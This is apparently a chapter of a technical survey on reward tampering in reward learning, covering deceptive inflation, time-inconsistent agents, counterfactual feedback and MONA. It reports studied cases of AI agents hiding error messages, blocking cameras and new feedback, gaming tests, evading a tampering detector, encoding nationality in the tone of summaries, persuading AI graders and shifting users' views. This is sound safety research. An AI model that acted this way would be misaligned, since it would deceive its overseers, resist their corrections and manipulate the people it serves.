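In all of the assistance games, the agent gains from hiding something only if doing so helps the human. An agent trained on human approval can gain from hiding something even when it doesn't help the human. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF with a human who compares episodes after seeing only part of each. The human estimates what happened from the observations and prefers the episode with the higher estimated value. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data selects the policy whose episodes look best to the human on average.

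Two kinds of error separate how an episode looks from what it is worth. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the human's estimate exceeds the true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 when the human errs in the other direction or not at all. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the truly optimal one:

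- *Deceptive inflation* increases the average overestimation error and makes the policy look better.
- *Overjustification* reduces the average underestimation error but lowers the true value.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar failure, to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The advisor is well informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

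In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA. The total reward is 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, 11 if it also installs CUDA successfully, −4 if the CUDA installation fails and the failure appears in the log, and −5 if it fails and the agent suppresses the error message. If the log mentions only the drivers, the human can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

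| Policy after the drivers | True value, case 1 | Looks like, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Looks like, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the human thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or an early stop. They value a silent log at ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2, which is better than a visible failure. They therefore value the policy of hiding errors at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is only 3. RLHF selects this policy, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

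In this example, the agent doesn't learn to hide failures if the human assigns a probability above 5/6 to a silent log meaning a hidden failure. But such suspicion can also cause overjustification. In case 2, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the human is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop, but the human would probably mistake stopping for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects the logged installation, which shows the human that nothing is hidden but lowers the true value by 3.5.

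Suppose observations are deterministic, and RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal but does not select one that is. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal one. If the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, the policy's apparent value matches its true value, much as the user in the reporting game stopped rewarding an agent they knew to be lying.

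In this model, the hidden error is part of the state, so the path is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → H₂ → R₂. Lang and colleagues leave out observations that depend directly on the agent's action, such as an agent's false account of its own results.

### What knowing the human's beliefs can recover

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF treats the human's judgment of the log as a judgment of the installation. If the learner were given the human's beliefs after each observation, it could interpret the feedback as a judgment based on those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback would then determine the value of each episode only up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy, and an *ambiguity*, which may affect it. The ambiguity consists of all changes to the reward function that leave the human's expected value unchanged for every observation.

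In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback reveals only an average over the two kinds of success. If the human considers them equally likely, true values of 11 for both fit the feedback exactly as well as 1 for success with honest logging and 21 for success with error hiding. A learner in case 1 that used the second pair of values would rate the hiding policy at ½ × 21 − ½ × 5 = 8 and the honest one at −1.5. It would still hide errors even with a perfect model of the human's beliefs.

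In other cases the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated human, two with CUDA and two with a similar task. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a learner given the human's beliefs found it in all but case 1. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting as it did in case 1. They also prove that without ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

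Nobody can write down a person's probabilities for every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features the person cares about. For computer code, these might be security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability among them. Because the reviewer believes none of the code is vulnerable, the learner cannot infer from the ratings how bad vulnerabilities are, and even a reward function that favors vulnerabilities would fit the ratings. Adding a piece of code whose vulnerability the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, provided the learner knows that the reviewer missed the other one.

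More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible episode are weighted sums of the features the person perceives in the examples. A belief model broader than the true one also works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

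The learner may also see only part of what happens. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers systems that observe a user's text and clicks but not their goals or state of mind. A reward model that scores only the latest observation can't distinguish users who look alike at that moment but have different histories. Tracking probabilities for the hidden state can help if those probabilities are accurate and there is enough preference data.

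### Telling tampering from useful withholding

An assistant that removes incompatible versions from a list and an agent that suppresses an error message both delete lines that a person would otherwise have read. Both use a path from the agent's action through the human's observation to the human's decision, but the assistant uses it to increase the human's utility, while the agent that suppresses the error uses it to increase its own.

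| What the machine withholds | Machine's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible versions, with two of five available versions compatible | rises from 0.4 to 1 | rises from 0.4 to 1 |
| Error messages, in case 1 | rises from 3.5 to 4.5 | falls from 3.5 to 3 |

To apply this test, the analyst draws a separate utility for the human, based on Θ*, even if the designer intends the human and the machine to share one. The analyst then calculates both utilities with and without the withholding, based on how the human actually responds. If the withholding raises only the machine's utility, the machine is tampering.

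The calculation has to use the true Θ* and the true facts, and the machine may be wrong about either. An assistant that misjudges compatibility would hide versions that work, and the human would have no reason to complain about options they never saw. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would be easy for the list of versions, since the assistant could show the incompatible ones under a separate heading. Disclosure would make the false GPU label ineffective, because a human who knew that both servers were CPU servers would go back to choosing by chip.

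## Changing the objective and redrawing the diagram

A standard agent has a reason to tamper with feedback because it maximizes the rewards it will receive after new feedback has changed the reward model. Designers can change what the agent maximizes without changing the world or the human. In the diagram, this changes the arrows into the utility nodes or which utility nodes count. Direct learning bases the reward on Θ*, but it needs a likelihood that nobody can check against data. Other designs keep an ordinary reward model and change how the agent uses it.

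### Planning with the current reward model

The simplest change is to score every plan with the reward model as it stands when the agent makes the plan. At step *k*, the agent maximizes

Σ R(Sᵢ; RM(D₁, …, D_k)), summed over the later steps *i*.

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function). They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

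Feedback that arrives after step *k* no longer has an arrow to the rewards that the agent maximizes at step *k*, so the path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂ disappears. In the three-state example, the user wants diamonds and the expert has said so. The agent therefore scores both policies using the expert's feedback, "diamond". Looking for diamonds twice still scores 0.5, but asking the fool and then taking a rock scores 0 instead of 1.

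New feedback still retrains the model, so the agent may pursue different goals at different steps. It might push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called *time inconsistency* (TI). TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents use the same reward function at each step, but make different assumptions about their own later actions.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later versions will maximize whatever the reward model has become by then. The versions have different utilities, so the analyst draws them as separate players. In the following table, a superscript shows which version each reward belongs to.

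| Node | Owner | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | version 1 | S₁, D₁ (information links) |
| R₂¹, R₃¹ | version 1 | D₁, and S₂ or S₃ respectively |
| A₂ | version 2 | S₂, D₁, D₂ (information links) |
| R₃² | version 2 | S₃, D₁, D₂ |

One path from the first action through feedback to version 1's reward remains:

A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹.

This would be an information path if one agent made both decisions for the same rewards, but A₂ belongs to another player, whose goal D₂ determines. Version 1 does best if version 2 has the same goal, which version 1 can ensure by preventing new feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of the grid world in which the agent flees both the expert and the fool, since either could change what its later versions collect.

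Under certain assumptions, preserving the reward function is the only incentive of this kind. "Preserving" here means that every policy that is best under the new reward function must also be best under the old one. The agent can therefore tolerate feedback that doesn't make its later behavior worse as judged by its current reward function.

The three assumptions for direct learning, applied here to the reward function, are that it doesn't affect states directly, carries no information about how they change, and scores only states. Each assumption excludes a different motive for changing the function. An agent whose reward function other parties can read might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that can learn from the user's reaction might change the function just to see what the user does.

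### Ignoring later changes

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and keep its present reward function. At the next step, it uses the updated function and again plans as if that one will last. The diagram of its objective at step 1 has a single player and omits the information link from D₂ to A₂. D₂ also has no arrow to the rewards, so no path leads from the first action through new feedback to a reward.

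The agent thus has no incentive to influence the feedback if feedback doesn't affect states directly and rewards depend only on states. The assumption about information is unnecessary because the agent plans as if its later versions won't see the new feedback.

An invented extension of the three-state example, with six states and five actions per episode, shows how the two agents differ. The user wants diamonds. After the first action, a visitor will arrive with new feedback unless the agent uses that action to lock the door. In one case, the opening report was incorrectly "rock" and the visitor is the expert. In the other, the opening report was correctly "diamond" and the visitor is the fool.

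| Visitor | Choice | TI-considering agent's score | TI-ignoring agent's score | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Lock the door | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expert | Leave it open | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Fool | Lock the door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fool | Leave it open | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

When the expert is on the way, the TI-considering agent expects one rock if it leaves the door open, because its later versions will switch to diamonds, and four rocks if it locks the door. The TI-ignoring agent expects five rocks if it leaves the door open, because it doesn't plan for the switch. It lets the expert in and then follows the correction. It also lets the fool in for the same reason, whereas the TI-considering agent protects a reward model that happens to be right. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents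 or to let the user change it.

For online reward modeling, correction usually matters more, since the initial reward model is expected to be wrong somewhere. But a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by blocking feedback or by keeping it available. If the quickest route to a diamond crosses the cable that carries the user's ratings, the agent will take that route and may cut the cable by accident. It also has no reason to visit the expert, so people have to bring it their feedback.

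It also does not prepare for a correction it can foresee. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent knows that its reward function will soon stop rewarding diamonds, but it starts the process anyway because the current function favors it.

The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent a developer gets. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates the value of an action using the action the agent takes next, so its estimates can include the effects of a changed policy. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it.

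### Scoring the agent by counterfactual feedback

Another design lets the agent plan for what it will learn without giving it control over the result. Developers choose a fixed *safe policy*, π_safe, and score the agent's behavior with a reward model trained on the feedback that π_safe would have received. This feedback is called *counterfactual* because π_safe never runs in the episode.

The analyst draws this as a *twin network*, which contains two copies of the episode with the same starting state and the same Θ*. A tilde marks the nodes of the counterfactual copy.

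| Node | Arrows into it |
|---|---|
| Sᵢ₊₁ | Sᵢ, Aᵢ |
| Dᵢ | Θ*, Sᵢ |
| Aᵢ | states and feedback so far (information links) |
| Ãᵢ | S̃ᵢ, with π_safe fixing the choice |
| S̃ᵢ₊₁ | S̃ᵢ, Ãᵢ |
| D̃ᵢ | Θ*, S̃ᵢ |
| Rᵢ | Sᵢ, D̃₁, …, D̃ₘ |

The reward combines the states that the agent actually brings about with feedback from the other copy. No directed path leads from the agent's actions to D̃, so the agent can't corrupt that feedback. The actual feedback D₂ affects the reward only through the agent's later action, along the path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. D₂ is useful for choosing that action because of the fork D₂ ← Θ* → D̃₂, which makes what the user says now evidence about what the user would have said to the safe policy. The agent's remaining incentive is to make D₂ more informative.

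To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. It takes a candidate policy and predicts the states and feedback that would follow from it.
2. From the whole sequence, past and predicted, it infers what it can about Θ* and predicts the feedback that π_safe would have received.
3. It feeds this counterfactual feedback to an ordinary reward model, which takes it at face value and returns a reward parameter.
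4. It scores the candidate by applying that parameter to the states predicted in step 1.
5. It repeats this for every candidate and takes the next action of the best one.

In Everitt and colleagues' larger grid world, π_safe stays in the left half of the map, where it can reach only the expert. An agent that has met both the expert and the fool can work out that π_safe would have heard the truth. In the three-state example, the counterfactual feedback is "diamond" as long as π_safe doesn't visit the fool. Two diamond searches then score 0.5, and asking the fool before taking a rock scores 0.

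The result depends on the safe policy being safe. If π_safe's first action is to visit the fool, the counterfactual feedback becomes "rock". The agent can then skip the fool and take two rocks for a score of 2, while the user gets nothing. An otherwise harmless policy can still fail here, because it must also encounter reliable sources of feedback. Everitt and colleagues suggest training π_safe to reasonable but subhuman competence in an isolated simulation.

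The agent also needs a reliable causal model. Let *w* be the probability it assigns to having heard "rock" if it had followed the safe policy. Collecting two rocks then has an expected score of 2*w*, and searching twice for the other item has an expected score of 0.5(1 − *w*), so the agent collects rocks whenever *w* is above 0.2. An agent that is 75% sure of the right answer (*w* = 0.25) would still collect the wrong item, because rocks are so much easier to find.

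The likelihood is easier to specify in this design than in direct learning, because the agent can in principle learn from experience how people give feedback, if the process works the same way in both copies of the episode. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward model's task is easier because it never has to interpret feedback that the agent has tampered with. The computation is about as demanding as full Bayesian inference. For systems that answer questions, they mention an approach by Stuart Armstrong that needs less computation. It randomizes whether the user reads the answer, since an unread answer can't influence the person who later judges it.

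The design also loses some of the benefit of online feedback. Suppose the agent finds a faster way to move diamonds that breaks windows, and the user objects. The safe policy never broke a window, so the feedback it would have received may contain no objection, and the reward model trained on that feedback may not penalize the damage. A safe policy that asks the user about hypothetical situations would cover more cases, but someone would have to think of the right questions.

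### Rewarding each step separately

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) keeps the feedback and shortens the agent's planning horizon. Farquhar and colleagues train each action to maximize

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes rewards from the end of an episode back to the actions that led to them. MONA doesn't, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer.

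In the diagram for one action, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes. Farquhar and colleagues write sᵢ for the state that action aᵢ produces. They prove that a MONA agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on sᵢ and on that step's reward and approval, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from sᵢ onward. The proof applies the single-decision criterion, so "has" here means "admits". For the MONA agent, no later state or reward meets the criterion, because none has a directed path to anything the action is chosen to maximize.

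In the numbering used for reward modeling, A₁ produces S₂ and its immediate reward is R₂. MONA therefore removes every tampering path from A₁ to R₃ but leaves the path A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂. The robot that bangs its head against a wall to press its own approval button would still gain reward if the approval came immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may try to make the overseer believe an action will turn out well. MONA only prevents the agent from using one step to set up an exploit in a later one.

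The gain from visiting the fool comes entirely from R₃, but whether MONA prevents the visit depends on the approval. The next table shows scores for the first action in the three-state example, for a user who wants diamonds.

| Approval | Look for a diamond | Ask the fool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 |
| What the overseer would expect to earn next by searching for a diamond | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
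| What the agent really earns next from the reward model | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In the last row, the overseer bases approval on the outcome, and by then the reward model has learned "rock". This restores the path that MONA removed, now through the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on what happened after the action. The options they describe range from an overseer who predicts how they would finish the task themselves to one who watches the whole episode and passes on the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

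### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Across ten runs per method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

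In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is a clearer numerical benchmark than the first setting provides.

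MONA reached roughly that level in five runs, while the ordinary agent exceeded it. A monitor checked the summaries for references to nationality but rarely penalized either agent. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers switched the nationality and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's didn't change.

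They then based approval on the decision a separate, frozen model made from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, even though it still optimized one step at a time. This is the failure in the table's last row, except that the frozen model's decision takes the place of the agent's next reward.

The third setting was the grid world with a camera, where agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers increased the number of boxes needed to block it, agents began doing so only at longer horizons, which fits the earlier formula for tampering that takes several steps. In another test, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behavior under MONA. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to tamper, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the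 exploit.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when a learned model supplies the approval. The baseline comes from data released with the original code. The ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With approval computed from an ideal policy, MONA tampered in none of them and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced that perfect approval with a score from two simple classifiers, the estimated chance of intended behavior minus the estimated chance of tampering.

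| Agent | Tampered | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each configuration once. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to discover tampering. Longer training could make it competent or lead it to tamper with the camera. The result does show that MONA's success with perfect approval is little evidence of how it would perform with the imperfect overseers that developers have.

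### What a short horizon gives up

MONA agents don't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. The standard example of such a strategy is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at each step, but it relies on the expert's view of what comes afterward.

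The MONA paper proposes the method for more capable systems whose plans people can't evaluate. It doesn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually notice reward hacking in them and correct it. Developers who use MONA also have to choose steps small enough to judge one at a time. In the programming task, the agent could have cheated within a single step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

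The theorem concerns incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behavior. An agent can set up a later exploit by accident if the action that prepares it also earns a high immediate reward. It may also pursue longer plans for reasons that this stage of training didn't create. Farquhar and colleagues mention models that have acquired a "character" from their developers, and cite an earlier argument by Richard Ngo that a model trained myopically may still learn to optimize over longer periods.

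### Comparing the designs

Designers can combine some of these objectives. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that learns by direct or counterfactual inference but is TI-ignoring about changes to the inference process. It would seek feedback and plan for what it might learn, but it would have no reason to stop developers from replacing a faulty process. If the inference went badly wrong, developers could substitute a process that always returns the current reward function.

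In the following table, "the usual three" means the three assumptions for direct learning, applied to the feedback or the reward function depending on the design.

| Design | Path removed | Incentive left | Assumptions | Response to legitimate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | new feedback → current version's reward | prevent new feedback | the usual three | avoids it, but follows it once it arrives |
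| TI-ignoring | every path through new feedback | none toward feedback | feedback doesn't affect states; rewards depend only on states | accepts it, but doesn't seek it or protect the channel |
| Direct learning | feedback → reward | learn Θ*, perhaps by coercion | the usual three; a correct likelihood | seeks it, if the likelihood is right |
| Counterfactual feedback | actual feedback → reward | learn what the safe policy would have heard, perhaps by coercion | the usual three; a reliable causal model; a policy that is really safe | seeks it as evidence, but may miss objections to behavior the safe policy never shows |
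| MONA | action → rewards after the current step | manipulate the current approval | approval independent of outcomes; steps small enough to judge | gains nothing later by blocking it; seeks it only if the overseer approves of asking |

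## Checking a diagram against the system it describes

Each of these designs removes a tampering incentive only if its diagram matches the system. An analyst who leaves out an arrow can apply the path rules correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Diagrams of reward learning tend to go wrong in four ways, and each requires a different check.

| Possible error | Check | Correction |
|---|---|---|
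| No arrow from the agent to the rater's judgment | Keep the work the same, change only how the agent presents it, and compare the ratings | Add an arrow from action to feedback that bypasses the quality of the work |
| Feedback drawn as separate from the state | Compare what people entered with what the learner received | Add an arrow from state to feedback |
| An objective that training does not pursue | Work out from the update rule which choices training reinforces, and test the trained system where these differ from the drawn objective | Redraw the utility nodes |
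| A goal drawn as fixed though it changes | Ask people what they want before and after they use the system, and compare them with people who didn't use it | Give the goal a node at each step, with arrows from earlier states and actions |

Three of these checks test for missing arrows. If changing the presentation alters the ratings, the arrow exists. If it doesn't, the analyst has ruled out only the changes they tried, and an agent in training may try many more.

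An arrow from an agent's actions to its raters shows that the agent can influence them, but not that it will use this influence. An experiment shows an *incentive* if using the influence raises the agent's reward, and a *learned behavior* if a trained agent does use it. A trained agent may also affect its raters by accident, with no incentive to do so.

### The arrow to the rater

A rater reacts to the agent's answer, so a diagram of rated answers always has an arrow from action to feedback. The usual mistake is to assume that the rating depends only on the answer's quality.

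*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested this assumption with language models as judges. It added persuasive wording to flawed solutions, using seven strategies that draw on Aristotle, and left the content unchanged. The judges often gave the persuasive versions higher scores, and every model tested was vulnerable. When the judges compared two solutions, the wording could overturn a correct ranking.

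Some developers use a language model to compare an agent's answer with a reference solution, and treat its verdict as the reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many strong models can accept an answer because of an opening such as "Solution", even though such wording isn't persuasive. Further training made the graders more robust.

*Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model to talk more like a human and rewarded it when a language model judged its replies to be human. The replies became strange, but the reward kept rising because the judge still classified them as human.

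*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to explicitly train a small model to persuade a larger one. The small model's persuasive gains became comparable to those of some larger models but stayed below those of the frontier models tested. The small model also became more persuasive toward two models that weren't used in its training, so replacing a grader may not remove the problem.

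A grader can also become unreliable without any influence from the agent. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model that proposes ways to improve language models and learns from a reward model's scores. At first, a frozen reward model was about as reliable as one that the researchers kept recalibrating. But the proposals changed during training, and from step 96 the ones that the frozen reward model favored did worse in practice than the alternatives for the same situation.

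An analyst can distinguish this failure from influence on the grader by keeping a copy of the original grader and having it score the same outputs. If its scores match those of the grader in use, the agent hasn't changed the grader. Nobody can copy a human rater, so the nearest substitute is someone who has never dealt with the agent.

| Experiment | Arrow tested | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| *Can You Trick the Grader?* | wording → grade | an incentive for any agent that such a judge rewards; no trained agent |
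| *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* | superficial features → grade | an incentive |
| *Echo-N1* | reply → grade | an incentive and a learned behavior |
| *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* | message → evaluator's beliefs | a deliberate incentive and a learned behavior |
| *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* | proposal → score from an unchanged grader | an incentive to exploit errors, with no influence on the grader |

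### Feedback stored in the agent's world

*REALab* stores all feedback in movable objects inside a simulated 3D world. In the main version, the distance between two blocks represents a number. The agent corrupts the next reading if it moves one block and every later reading if it moves the other.

The formal model separates the feedback that the overseer gives from the feedback that the agent receives:

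Dᵢ₊₁ = δ(Sᵢ, Kᵢ)

D̃ᵢ₊₁ = c(Sᵢ₊₁, Kᵢ, Dᵢ₊₁)

Kᵢ is the agent's question to the overseer, δ gives the true answer, and *c* is any change the world makes to that answer before it reaches the agent. The tilde here marks the feedback as received. The tampering path runs A₁ → S₂ → D̃₂ and then to the reward the agent computes from D̃₂.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this world. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the written and received values ever differed by more than 10.

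| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
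| Secure reward channel, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Moving the blocks changed the received reward far more than the apples could, so this result shows that the agent had an incentive to use the arrow from state to feedback and learned to do so.

The last row helps interpret the others because its agent has a secure reward and gains nothing by disturbing the blocks, but did so in 6% of episodes. *REALab* acknowledges that it has no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the equipment working, and recommends comparing each agent with a baseline.

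The detector's failure shows the limits of a negative test. The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent trained without it. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. This agent learned to alternate between the blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cutoff.

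Outside a simulator, developers can log what people enter and compare it with the data that reaches training. They shouldn't rely on raters to spot a false record. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped participants' stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

The standard accuracy measure for reward models may also fail to detect the damage. Wu had to corrupt between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal, but this hardly changed the models' accuracy on pairs of answers. With half the labels corrupted, choosing answers with the reward model was no better than choosing at random, although the model's scores kept rising. These experiments tested the arrow from recorded feedback to reward, but they involved no agent that could benefit from the corruption, so they don't show that an agent has an incentive to tamper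 or learns to do so.

### The objective that training pursues

Decoupled approval keeps the arrow from state to feedback but changes what the agent learns from it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and learns only from the overseer's answer.

Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the approval the agent receives. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that still chooses each action half the time tampers just as often when it asks about work as when it asks about tampering. This raises the approval for both actions by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for tampering, so training favors work.

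The proof for policy gradients, which raise the probability of choices that receive good feedback, follows the same reasoning. Let π(k | s) be the probability of asking about action *k* in state *s*, and *b* the amount that the world adds to the answer. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + b) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b] × E[∇ log π(k | s)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The expectations separate because *b* depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*. The final factor is always 0, since the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is the update that honest feedback would have produced.

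An analyst can wrongly predict tampering by drawing the received approval as the agent's utility. The diagram would then show a path from the action through the state to that approval, but training never credits the action taken with the approval that follows it. An analyst can also make the reverse error and miss tampering. Decoupled Q-learning needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, tampering in the apple task rose from 12% to 19%, although the overseer's feedback followed the same rule. Uesato and colleagues therefore examine which policy the algorithm itself settles on and which way each update pushes the policy.

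The proof concerns the incentive to tamper, while the experiments measure learned behavior. In the experiments, a network trained on secure rewards supplied the approval, so they don't test a fallible overseer. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. That assumption fails for what the paper calls *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback on questions about themselves. An assistant flattering its user into approving of flattery would be an example.

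A diagram may also show an objective that developers state and then undermine in training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open language model, gpt-oss-20b, on constitutions that prohibited gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded such gaming. They evaluated the trained model on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating.

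On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on a constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. The experiment tested the arrow from test results to reward, and showed both an incentive and a learned behavior. It did not involve influencing raters. A diagram with the constitution as the only utility would not have predicted the result.

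### When the goal itself changes

Most of the diagrams so far have no arrow into Θ*, so the agent can affect what people say but not what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) has the rule

(sᵢ₊₁, θᵢ₊₁) ~ T(· | sᵢ, θᵢ, aᵢ).

θᵢ is the person's state of mind at step *i*, not a fitted parameter. It includes anything that affects how they judge the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. For each θ, a reward function R_θ gives the value that a person in that state of mind would assign to each step. The same step can therefore have several values, and the model doesn't specify which one counts.

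In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he keeps or regains his original views.

| Bob's views | Value of doing nothing | Value of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the views Bob holds at that step. Influencing him costs 100 at first and earns 100 at every later step. Over *n* steps, constant influence earns

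−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200,

while doing nothing earns 10*n*. With two steps, influence earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. With three, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The shortest path is A₁ → θ₂ → R₂. It has the same shape as the path an agent uses to edit its own reward parameter, but here the parameter is a person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it, an agent with a sufficiently long horizon has an incentive to cause the change.

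Shortening the planning horizon can create other incentives. For example, suppose clickbait earns a recommender more right away but leaves users disillusioned. The recommender will choose clickbait if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans far enough ahead.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's views develop, compared with doing nothing. This is broader than the path criterion because it covers side effects. An agent rewarded only for acting at random gains nothing by changing people, but its random actions may change them anyway. Checking whether a system changes people's goals therefore requires a comparison group without the system, even if the diagram has no path through the goal to the reward.

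### Why the arrows don't settle legitimacy

The paper gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once energized, she values it at 100 and wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even at times when she is tired.

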